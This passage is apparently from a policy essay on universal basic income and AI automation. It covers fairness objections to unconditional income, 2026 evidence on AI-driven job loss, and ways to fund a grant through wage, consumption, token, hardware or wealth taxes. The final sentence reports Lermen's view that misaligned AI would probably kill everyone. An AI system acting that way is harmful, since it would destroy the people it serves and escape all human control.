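Automation weakens the objection that Rawls, Elster and White share. If the standard working day fell to one hour, a surfer would have only one more hour of leisure than a worker, and Rawls could hardly treat that hour as worth a whole minimum income. If there were no working day, the surfer would have no extra leisure, Rawls's condition that fruitful work be available would fail, and there would be few workers for the surfer to exploit.

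White's concession about inherited machines would also matter more. If machines produced nearly all output, and people now dead had built the first of them, a basic income funded from that output would resemble a share of the island's machines, which White allows people to take without working. This would not be true at first, because living people designed and paid for today's AI systems. The case for an income without duties would therefore be weakest during the transition, when displaced workers need help most, and would grow stronger with each generation.

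Those workers have another defence. Lazy is a parasite by van Donselaar's test because he is better off, and Crazy worse off, than if the other did not exist. A bookkeeper who lost her wages to a machine would have been better off if its owner had never installed it, so a grant that only replaces what she lost does not exploit the owner. It is less clear whether this defence covers her children, who may never have had a wage to lose.

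The argument from need that Nieswandt criticises excuses people from contributing only because there is no work for them, so the duty would return if jobs did. On Van Parijs's argument, by contrast, people are collecting what is already theirs, and the job market affects only the amount.

Some jobs may also remain, but too few for everyone who wants one. The duty to contribute could then become a claim to a share of the work. The philosopher Andrew Levine defends a right not to work, but he notes that similar reasoning supports a right to a job for people for whom nothing else can replace one. Van Parijs counts the advantages of a job besides pay as part of its rent. If only a few people had jobs and many others badly wanted one, those advantages might be worth more than the wage, and it would be natural to divide up the hours instead of taxing the pay.

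Firms are unlikely to shorten hours at full pay on their own, as Nieswandt shows with the example of a shoe factory. A hundred workers each make twenty pairs a day until the owner buys robots that halve the time each pair takes. The owner could halve the shift at full pay, dismiss half the workers, or keep everyone on the same hours and make 4,000 pairs a day. The last option is the most profitable, as long as people will buy the extra shoes. Even a factory owned by its workers could not keep the shorter shift for long, because its labour would cost twice as much per pair as its rivals'. American workers have become about five times as productive since 1947, yet most still report working forty hours a week or more. Nieswandt credits past cuts in hours to strikes and laws rather than machines.

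She concludes that automation is unlikely to end work. Her example depends on robots that still need a person for the finishing touches, and she wrote in 2020, when many researchers expected AI to remain limited to narrow, repetitive tasks. AI models have since gone far beyond that. But she is still right that a society will have to legislate if it wants everyone to have some of the remaining work.

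### The work that remains

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, think the duty to contribute would survive even near-total automation, though in a different form. They define work as activity that meets other people's needs, paid or not. They expect robots to take over most physical care, such as cleaning, lifting and preparing meals. The work left to people would be what they call affective care, meaning attention, sympathy and love, because they think a machine that feels nothing cannot provide it. Physical and affective care are also hard to separate, since a parent who drives a child to practice talks to the child on the way.

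Women do most of this work now, and free time alone may not change that. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite Australian figures on childcare:

| Couple | Mother's weekly hours | Father's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both earn | 23 | 12 |
| Only the mother earns | 21 | 19 |

Fathers at home do seven hours more than fathers in two-earner couples, so having more time makes some difference. But they still do less than their partners, who also have jobs. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns conclude that a future without paid jobs could leave women looking after people while men enjoyed themselves, which they call free-riding. The charge is stronger against these men than against the surfers. A surfer who lives on taxes on machines takes little from other people, but someone else has to do every hour of care he avoids.

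Their remedy is compulsory service, in which everyone does a fair share of care within the family or for strangers. They admit that some people would be bad at it and that compulsion limits freedom to choose an occupation, but reply that only those who want to leave the work to others would feel forced. This seems too quick. A man might be willing to do his part but be so awkward with frail people that everyone would prefer him to do other work, such as mending roofs. A society could instead pay carers well on top of a basic income, so that nobody would take the work out of desperation. That would reward carers, though most of them might still be women.

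### Paying people who take part

Barry accepts the reciprocity objection but still supports a basic income at subsistence level. It would let people leave an abusive husband, study between jobs, or take badly paid work without losing their benefits, and he thinks these gains outweigh the annoyance of supporting some people who surf instead of working. White replies that the gains justify a basic income only if no other policy would secure them with fewer moral drawbacks.

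The best-known alternative is the participation income, which the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in the 1990s. It would go to anyone who took part in society in an approved way, without a means test. Paid work, self-employment, full-time education or training, intensive care for others and approved voluntary work would all qualify. Atkinson wanted it to supplement social insurance, and he doubted that voters would accept a payment with no conditions. White cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who found that the most durable American benefits, such as Social Security and the 1944 GI Bill for veterans, went to people the public saw as contributors.

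Someone would have to decide what counts as contributing. Ines never sells her paintings, so the hours she spends on them would probably not qualify, though the same hours might if she enrolled in art school. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would ask whether an activity meets the needs of people beyond one's own circle. By that test, raising a child counts as work and cheering up a friend with a round of golf does not, but a surfer who teaches the neighbours' children to swim falls somewhere in between. Widerquist argues that if a landlord contributes merely by letting others use the land, then people who have given up their claim to that land also contribute, so everyone would qualify.

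Barry predicted that checking all this would take an enormous bureaucracy with arbitrary powers, and that fraud would be easy. He thought a participation income might be politically necessary at the start, but that its cost and intrusiveness would lead governments to abandon it or drop the conditions. A wide definition would reduce the intrusion, but then almost everyone would qualify, and the test would do little except exclude people who are bad at forms, who might well include Tess.

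White would limit how much unconditional income people can receive instead of judging how they spend their time. He suggests a lump sum for education, training or starting a business, and an unconditional income that runs out. In one version, a person could draw 20,000 pounds over a working life and at most 8,000 in any year, enough for two and a half years at the full rate. Ordinary benefits would continue for anyone who was looking for work. This would help someone through a divorce or a change of career without supporting anyone who wanted to surf all their life. The plan is badly suited to permanent job loss, because people who had used up their allowance would have to keep applying for jobs that did not exist to get benefits.

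White's own distinctions suggest a scheme that might last longer. A government could pay everyone an unconditional income from natural resources and inherited wealth, and attach conditions only to payments funded by taxes on wages. In the village, 100 of a 500 grant might be unconditional at first, with the other 400 reserved for people who take part. As machines built by earlier generations came to produce more of the village's income, the unconditional part would grow and officials would have less to check.

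## How much work AI has displaced and whether the loss will last

Bourne would wait for evidence of mass job loss before creating a new entitlement, while Korinek and Juelfs would start a small UBI before that evidence exists. The choice depends partly on how much work AI has already taken, which no government agency counts. Economists infer it from figures that agencies and companies collect for other purposes.

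### What the unemployment rate misses

American unemployment fell from 4.1 percent in October 2026 to 4 percent in November, one percentage point below the threshold for action in Anthropic's framework. But Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 86,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that the Labor Department lowered its earlier job figures for September and October by 78,000.

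The unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In a town of 100 adults where 60 have jobs and 4 are looking, the rate is 6.3 percent. If two of the four stop looking, it drops to 3.2 percent, although nobody has hired them. In November the American labour force shrank by 178,000, and participation, the share of adults who have work or are looking for it, slipped to 61.8 percent.

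Participation can fall because discouraged workers stop looking for jobs, but it also falls when people retire. With almost no net immigration, the country also needs fewer new jobs than it used to in order to keep unemployment from rising. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough. Wages offer a rough check on these explanations. If employers wanted more staff and could not find them, they would raise pay. PBS News described November's wage growth as weak, which suggests that employers wanted fewer people. They may have had reasons other than AI, since CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

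A national rate can also hide trouble in one part of the economy. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) notes that the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total, and that large sectors have often shrunk while the rest of the labor market stayed healthy. This time, unusually, the shrinking sectors are ones that normally grow.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

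Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the latest totals, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives this year's AI figures. The figures for 2025 come from BenefitsPRO (2025) and those for May from CME Group (2026).

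| Period | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Job cuts blamed on AI have more than doubled in a year, while total job cuts have fallen by 41 percent. AI's share has grown partly because other cuts have shrunk, above all government cuts, which fell by 92 percent. The monthly figures for AI swing too much to track what the technology can do. They dropped in October and recovered in November, so a few large companies' announcements must drive them.

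Announced job cuts are plans, and some are years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and CME Group advises caution because the Challenger count does not separate cuts due soon from distant ones. Employers also don't always give the real reason for cuts. A company whose sales are poor, or that hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, noted that the companies citing AI in November included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)). This range makes it harder to dismiss the trend as a habit of one industry.

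In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI, such as data labeller, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of American workers would be about five million people, far more than the 214,218 cuts blamed on AI that Challenger has counted since 2023. Challenger's count leaves out unannounced layoffs. The survey relies on workers' guesses about their employers' motives, and 3 percent of its sample is fewer than forty people. The true number of layoffs probably lies between the two figures, and neither includes people who were never hired because of AI.

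### Young workers and the jobs they did not get

Payroll records are better suited to detecting reduced hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. It finds no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can largely do, is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

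The 19 percent is a relative figure, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Suppose there were 100 young programmers and 100 young care assistants at the start. If the number of care assistants rises to 110, a 19 percent gap leaves 89 programmers. If it rises to 125, the same gap leaves 101 programmers, one more than at the start.

There is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanations for the decline, such as over-hiring or interest rates. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16 percent relative decline after controlling for shocks to individual firms, such as a fall in one company's sales. The decline persisted when they left out technology companies, which were notorious for over-hiring, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. These results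 do not rule out every alternative, because a firm facing expensive credit might stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring junior receptionists. Fortune reported that critics disputed the study as soon as the first version appeared.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same damage in government survey data. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without a degree, and found no significant rise by any of these comparisons. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

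Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. She probably earns less than she would have writing software, but an unemployment benefit would not help her.

The best evidence on cause comes from Denmark, where officials know which firms use AI and can see every wage payment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with the path it had been on before. Relative to their earlier paths, employment at adopters fell behind employment at non-adopters by 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay people off. The shortfall was 25 percent in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent in others. Wages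 did not change.

Still, firms that grew unusually fast during the pandemic would also have fallen behind their earlier path, and they may have been quicker to try AI. The effect was too small to show up in Denmark's total employment. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), about 33.4 million Americans would hold white-collar jobs today if white-collar employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 path, but only 31.9 million do. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy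 added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall of 1.5 million comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on the baseline. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the economist Gad Levanon, extends the trend of 2015 to 2019, when office industries grew by 1.9 percent a year, and finds a shortfall of 3 million jobs. The longer period includes the financial crisis, so its trend is flatter. Over seven years, an extra half a percentage point of annual growth raises the benchmark by about 3.5 percent, which is more than a million jobs in industries of this size. The two estimates may also cover somewhat different industries.

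The timing of the decline in white-collar employment is evidence that AI did not start it. The decline began in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT and before many firms had reorganised around it. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), companies first reversed the over-hiring of 2021 and 2022, then found that streamlined processes let them manage with fewer staff, and only in 2025 and 2026 began to cut further because of AI or in expectation of it. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also say that over-hiring and higher interest rates may explain some of the gap.

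If the Danish proportion of one quarter held in the United States, AI would account for roughly 375,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs. This is only a rough guide, because American firms may use AI more intensively and the Danish figure mostly reflects early adopters. But it suggests that the 1.5 million is the total shortfall in office jobs, not the number lost to AI. The researchers found one more direct sign of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy.

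### Tasks automated and tasks created

Whether the lost work comes back depends on how quickly new tasks for people appear compared with how quickly automation takes over existing ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) builds on a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which labour and capital divide the economy's tasks between them. In that model, automation increases capital's share of the tasks, and new tasks that need people increase labour's share.

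Suppose an economy has T tasks, each taking an equal share of spending, and people do H of them. Machines then take over a of the human tasks while firms invent n new ones, of which AI can do m from the start. Labour's share of income becomes

(H − a + n − m) / (T + n)

If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over 12 of those 60, the economy needs 30 new human tasks to bring the labour share back to 60 percent (78 of 130). If AI can do half of the new tasks, the share would be about 48 percent, and if it can do all of them, 37 percent.

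Workers may still gain if output grows fast enough. If their share of output falls to 48 percent, total wages hold steady if output rises by about 24 percent. Workers do better than this if machine-made goods become cheaper and customers spend the savings on goods and services that require human labor.

Past machines left m close to zero. A power loom could not do its factory's bookkeeping, so each new task went to a person by default. A general AI model can attempt a new task on the day someone thinks of it. Because people need time to retrain, even a task that AI takes two years to master may never support a career. Some of the new jobs in Dixon's survey, such as data labelling, look fragile for this reason. Others, such as checking that AI systems comply with the law, may last longer because someone has to answer for the result. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up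 with jobs* explains that official statistics can struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, so they may be slow to show which kind is more common.

### Forecasts and how they have fared

In *Workforce in motion*, McKinsey researchers Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs than automation replaces for at least a decade, but that about 11 million workers, and possibly as many as 16 million, may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the worst-paid two fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail. So even under this forecast of no overall job loss, millions of people would need support for years.

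Forecasts of full automation are a poor guide to when people will lose their jobs. In a survey that Korinek and Juelfs cite, AI researchers gave even odds of AI doing all human work by the early 2060s, but an employer can cut half a department long before AI can do every job.

Forecasts of job loss have tended to be premature. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution's forecast for the 1960s was wrong. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and warned of double-digit unemployment. A year and a half later unemployment stood at 4 percent, and by June 2026 Amodei and Altman had both walked back their predictions, according to Fortune. However, Amodei's five-year period doesn't end until 2030, and the gap for young workers has widened steadily since August 2025.

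Forecasts have also often underestimated what AI can do. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs thought AI was nowhere near doing all human work. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on one widely used coding test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Firms reorganise much more slowly than models improve, and the Danish shortfall nearly doubled after its second year. Small effects in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the effects will stay small.

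### Signs of a lasting loss

Several measures should move differently depending on whether the labour market is adjusting or demand for labour is falling for good.

| Measure | Temporary disruption | Lasting fall in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Office hiring once interest rates fall | Recovers | Stays low |
| Gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Narrows as they move into other careers | Spreads to experienced workers |
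| Pay in jobs that AI cannot do | Rises as spending shifts there | Falls as displaced people crowd in |
| Participation among people aged 25 to 54 | Returns to its earlier level | Keeps falling |
| New tasks | Firms recruit people for them | Firms give them to AI from the start |

No single row is enough evidence on its own. A long recession could keep hiring and participation low for years even if AI had no effect, and better pay for electricians might reflect a temporary boom in data-centre construction. The combination to worry about is pay and employment falling in many occupations at once while output keeps growing. In a recession output would fall too, and a shortage of workers would push pay up.

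Late 2026 does not fit that pattern. Experienced workers have kept their jobs, and the interest-rate test has not happened yet because rates are still high. Pay is the most important measure to watch, since it may fall well before unemployment rises.

Changes in entry-level hiring may take the longest to interpret. If firms stop training beginners and AI cannot do senior work, they will run short of senior staff in about ten years, and pay for beginners should recover. If AI can do the senior work by then, firms will not need the people they didn't train. Even if pay recovers, someone who turned 23 in 2026 could spend a decade in worse jobs, so a disruption that is temporary for the economy may last for much of that person's working life.

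## What a basic income would cost and who would pay

If AI keeps many people out of good jobs for years, a government that wants to support everyone will need a way to fund that support. Yang's proposed 1,000 dollars a month is a useful benchmark for the United States because much of the American debate has used it.

### The sum for the United States

The United States had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying each of them 12,000 dollars a year would cost 3.24 trillion dollars. The table compares this with the federal accounts for the year to September 2026, from BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The GDP figure is based on the estimate in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate*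 (2026) that federal spending was 22.9 percent of GDP.

| | Amount | Grant as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $32.3 trillion | 10% |
| Federal spending | $7.40 trillion | 44% |
| Federal revenue | $5.40 trillion | 60% |

Including children at the full rate would raise the cost to 4.1 trillion, and Bourne's estimate of 3.7 trillion lies between the two. The government already borrows 1.99 trillion a year, so it has no spare revenue. It could cut other benefits, but a pensioner who gave up 2,000 a month from Social Security for a grant of 1,000 would lose half her income.

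Many people would pay for some or all of their own grant. If the money came from a flat tax on wages, which make up about 60 percent of GDP, the rate would be about 17 percent on top of existing taxes. Someone earning 50,000 dollars would pay 8,300 and receive 12,000, a net gain of 3,700. Someone earning 150,000 would pay 25,000 and receive the same grant, a net loss of 13,000. Someone earning about 72,000 would break even.

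In the village with the 500 grant, the net cost was 30 percent of the gross cost. The village's earnings are about as unequal as American incomes. Its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.40. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) puts the American figure before redistribution at 0.42. If the net cost were also 30 percent of the gross cost in the United States, it would be about 970 billion dollars, or 3 percent of GDP. This is only a rough estimate, because countries with the same Gini coefficient can have quite different income distributions. The tax rate would be 17 percent whatever the net cost.

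### When wages shrink

The US government depends heavily on taxing wages. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied 85 percent of federal revenue in the seven months through April 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Withheld taxes, mostly from paychecks, supplied two thirds of federal revenue.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are almost the same as they would have been without AI, while output is 32 percent higher. The 17 percent wage tax would still pay for a 12,000 grant, but the grant would equal only 7.6 percent of output instead of 10. People who lived on it would fall behind as the country got richer. If output instead doubled and labour's share fell to 20 percent, total wages would drop by a third. Keeping the grant at 12,000 would then require a wage tax of 25 percent, and keeping it at a tenth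 of output would require 50 percent.

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, an article on the site of the technology policy think tank ITIF, Long (2026) calls this concern likely overstated and advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. Employment figures for late 2026 partly support her, since experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. But as the Swiss proposal showed, a wage tax is a poor way to fund insurance against wages disappearing, even if it works today.

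### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would turn to consumption taxes first. They show that a constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth people already hold. With a 25 percent tax on spending, a worker who earns 100 can buy goods worth 80 before tax, and someone with savings of 1,000 can buy goods worth 800, the same as if the government had taken 20 percent of each. People who own machines therefore pay the tax when they spend the proceeds, even if nobody earns a wage. The tax doesn't make saving less attractive, because the rate is the same now and later.

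If households spend two thirds of GDP, a tax of 15 percent on everything they buy would raise the 10 percent of GDP needed for the grant. But it would raise prices, so 12,000 dollars would buy only what 10,400 bought before. Raising the grant to make up the difference would take a tax of nearly 18 percent.

Consumption taxes are usually criticized for falling hardest on people who spend all they have. An equal grant more than offsets this for the poorest, but very rich owners would still pay little as long as they saved most of their income. Korinek and Lockwood add that AI systems might one day use much of the economy's output for their own growth, which a tax on human spending would miss. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at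 about 4 percent a year. If that capital were worth three times yearly output, the tax would raise 12 percent of GDP, enough for the grant.

### Taxing capital gains and profits

A higher capital gains tax, one of Amodei's suggestions, would bring in money irregularly. American law taxes a gain only when the owner sells, so someone whose AI shares rise from 1 million dollars to 10 million owes no tax on the gain until they sell. The government would have to pay a UBI every month, including the months after a stock market crash.

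Taxing investment returns could also discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will put up the money, from rents, which are anything they earn above that. Suppose investors will build a data centre for a return of 7 percent a year, and it earns 12. They will still build it if a tax takes half of the extra 5, leaving them 9.5, but not if it takes half of the whole 12, leaving them 6. Taxing only rents is clearly better, but officials would struggle to identify them. A fund that backs ten start-ups may need one large success to cover nine failures, and that success looks like a rent to anyone who ignores the failures.

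Corporate income tax has the advantage of taxing profits every year, but it currently raises little. Receipts fell by 86 billion dollars, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). This implies receipts of about 270 billion dollars, or 7 percent of federal revenue. The tax would have to raise about nine times as much to pay for the grant alone. Companies can also deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment. Korinek and Lockwood point out that these deductions can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy, which matters when AI companies are borrowing to build.

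### Taxing automation and computing

Wossnig reviews several American proposals from 2026 to tax AI use. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, a fragment of text that an AI model reads or writes. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token bills, with the money held in a separate account for displaced workers. Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI models.

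A fixed charge per token would be hard to set. Wossnig quotes an estimate that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A charge of 1 dollar per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of 10 dollars, but after such a fall the price is 5 cents and the charge is twenty times that. AI companies also decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could count fewer tokens and owe less tax for the same work. Weinberg's percentage surcharge avoids both problems, but if it applies only to American providers, it still makes foreign AI cheaper by comparison.

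Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing robots and computers used in production, because such taxes discourage investment while people still do much of the work. They accept taxes on AI services that consumers buy. Those services are a much smaller tax base, since most displacement happens inside firms. A general consumption tax would still cover the firms' output when customers bought it.

An automation tax meant to slow layoffs raises less money the better it works. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the tax that corrects firms' incentives would raise 3.6 for every 100 the firms used to pay in wages. The grant would need almost 17 for every 100.

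Owners can't move land abroad to escape a tax, and taxing land does not reduce its supply. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5 percent of income comes from natural resources, so even a government that took all of that income could pay only half the grant.

### Owning the assets

A public wealth fund would collect income as a shareholder without necessarily discouraging investment. Its main problem is acquiring the shares. At a 5 percent return, the fund would need about 65 trillion dollars of assets to pay the grant, twice the country's GDP. Buying them would take decades of taxes or heavy borrowing. Seizing them would be cheaper, but investors would expect it to happen again, which is why Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise tax on existing wealth impractical. They still recommend building up public stakes early to complement other taxes.

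### Why the funding matters more than the grant

Growiec and colleagues compare these sources in a single model, in which output requires both hardware, such as factories, robots and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Workers keep a substantial share of income while some essential thinking still needs people, but their share falls towards zero once AI can do all of it. The share earned by AI software also falls eventually, because software is easy to copy onto any available hardware. Hardware becomes the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to its owners.

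They then argue that an equal payment alone does nothing to inequality, because it leaves the gap between any two people unchanged. If the village gave everyone 500 a month and charged everyone 500 to pay for it, nobody would be better or worse off, and the Gini would stay at 0.40. If a 25 percent tax on earnings paid for the same grant, the gap between richest and poorest would narrow from 4,000 to 3,000 and the Gini would fall to 0.30.

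This holds when the money comes from within the country, so that average income stays the same. If the village received the 500 from outside, every gap would remain but the Gini would fall to 0.32, because a gap of 4,000 is smaller relative to a higher average income. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Gini would change, but call the effect slight. An equal payment also matters a great deal to someone with no other income, whatever its effect on inequality.

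The choice of tax determines how much inequality falls. In their model, taxing hardware and paying out the proceeds works both before and after AI replaces human thinking. A consumption tax works less well because it falls on everyone's spending. A token tax helps at first, while AI companies earn a lot from their software, but its effect fades as software's share of income shrinks. They also favour universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of capital, provided people could not sell it. Otherwise the shares would soon end up with the rich again.

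This conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's advice to avoid taxing computers until late in the transition, because the two papers judge policies by different standards. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how investors would respond to a tax, so their model can rank taxes by their effect on inequality but cannot show how much investment a high tax on hardware would discourage. Korinek and Lockwood weigh that loss directly.

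A UBI also does little to change who owns the machines. In Wossnig's simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63 without intervention. Income taxes that fund a UBI leave it nearly unchanged, while taxes on wealth lower it to about 0.15. So a country could pay a generous UBI and still leave control of its economy with a few families.

### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for a UBI. He puts the UBI's cost at 11 percent of GDP, based on the same 12,000 dollars and an earlier GDP figure. His model assumes that machines can do 42 percent of tasks, that no new tasks appear, and that costs such as computing and safety take up 60 percent of AI income. If the government collects 14.5 percent of the remaining income, AI would have to make the automated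 tasks about 5.6 times as productive as automation did before AI. If it collects a third, the threshold falls to 3.2 times. Nayebi describes the scale as "not obviously science-fictional".

The income this requires is much harder to believe. If costs take 60 cents of each dollar AI earns and the government takes 14.5 percent of the remaining 40 cents, the government receives 5.8 cents. The table shows how much AI would have to earn at that rate and at higher ones.

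| Government's share after costs | Productivity needed | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 28% |

The first row is impossible because AI income is part of GDP in the model and cannot exceed it, a limit Nayebi's formula does not impose. With these costs and current taxes, therefore, no level of AI capability would pay for the grant. At a one-third share, the grant could be paid for only if wages had almost disappeared.

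The main problem is the assumption about costs. If costs took 20 percent instead of 60, a one-third share would fund the grant once AI earned 42 percent of GDP. Much of what AI companies spend also becomes income for chip makers and power companies, which the government can tax. Nayebi's more general conclusion, that better tax collection can substitute for a great deal of technical progress, still holds after the correction. He adds that breaking up AI monopolies would shrink the profits available to tax, even if it helped customers.

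### The cost to later generations

All these calculations ignore how families adapt over decades. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, model families who save, work and invest in their children's skills, and find that a UBI causes large welfare losses, however the government pays for it. Much of the loss arises because higher taxes make skills less rewarding, so parents invest less in their children's skills. The next generation then earns less, and the government must raise tax rates again. An earlier version of the paper found that older people gain while younger people and future generations lose.

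This is a serious objection to a large UBI in an economy like today's. It has less force in the economy that Korinek and Juelfs describe, because parents lose little by neglecting skills that no employer will pay for. Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work, which is milder than a collapse in the value of all labour. Even so, they suggest that during a transition a UBI may help workers whose skills have become obsolete, while better education prepares their children for the jobs that remain.

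### Countries without AI companies

Public finances suffer more in a country that buys its AI from abroad. Suppose a British law firm spends 45,000 pounds a year on a clerk. Wossnig notes that across rich countries taxes take about a third of what a worker costs, so the government collects 15,000. The firm then replaces her with American software for 20,000 a year. Its profit rises by 25,000, on which it pays 6,250 in corporate tax at 25 percent. The firm deducts the 20,000 licence fee as a business expense, and the fee becomes income in the United States. The British government loses 8,750 a year in revenue and now has to support the clerk as well.

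In Wossnig's simulation, the lasting profits from AI end up in licence fees of this kind. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing mostly miss them, but the customer's country can reach them by taxing either the AI company's local revenue or the fee as it leaves the country. Withholding 20 percent of the law firm's fee would recover 4,000 pounds.

In the cautious version of the simulation, these fees equal about an eighth of the importing country's output, so funding a UBI worth 10 percent of GDP would take 80 percent of them. If AI companies' pricing power grows, the fees could reach a quarter of output, and the same UBI would take 40 percent. Meanwhile, foreign owners would also be buying the country's capital, and in the cautious version they come to own about 70 percent of it.

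An AI company with no serious rival could respond to a high levy by raising its prices, so customers in the importing country would pay the tax. Nayebi warns that countries competing to attract data centres may offer low taxes, which would make it harder for other countries to collect theirs. He therefore wants countries to coordinate their reporting rules and audits.

Growiec and colleagues point out that measured inequality in an importing country could fall, because the richest beneficiaries of AI would live elsewhere. In that case, its residents would be more equal but poorer. A country that already owns foreign assets is better protected. Norway invests its petroleum revenue in a public fund, and Singapore can spend up to half the expected long-run returns on its reserves. Countries with neither AI companies nor savings would depend on taxing foreign firms or on help from abroad.

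### Whether the payments would last

All these plans assume that the government will keep collecting the money and paying it out. Lermen (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future*, doubts that it will. He argues that work gives people leverage over their rulers, because even the worst rulers have needed their subjects to produce things. People whose labour is worthless cannot strike, and if machines also replaced the police and the army, people could not rebel either. He points to resource-dependent countries, many of which have poor populations and no democratic institutions.

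Norway also gets part of its income from natural resources, and its citizens share the proceeds. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. If so, citizens should secure their claim on AI income while employers and governments still need them. Lermen's argument is strongest for a world in which machines already do everything, including enforcing the law, but he thinks misaligned AI would probably kill everyone before the world reached that point.

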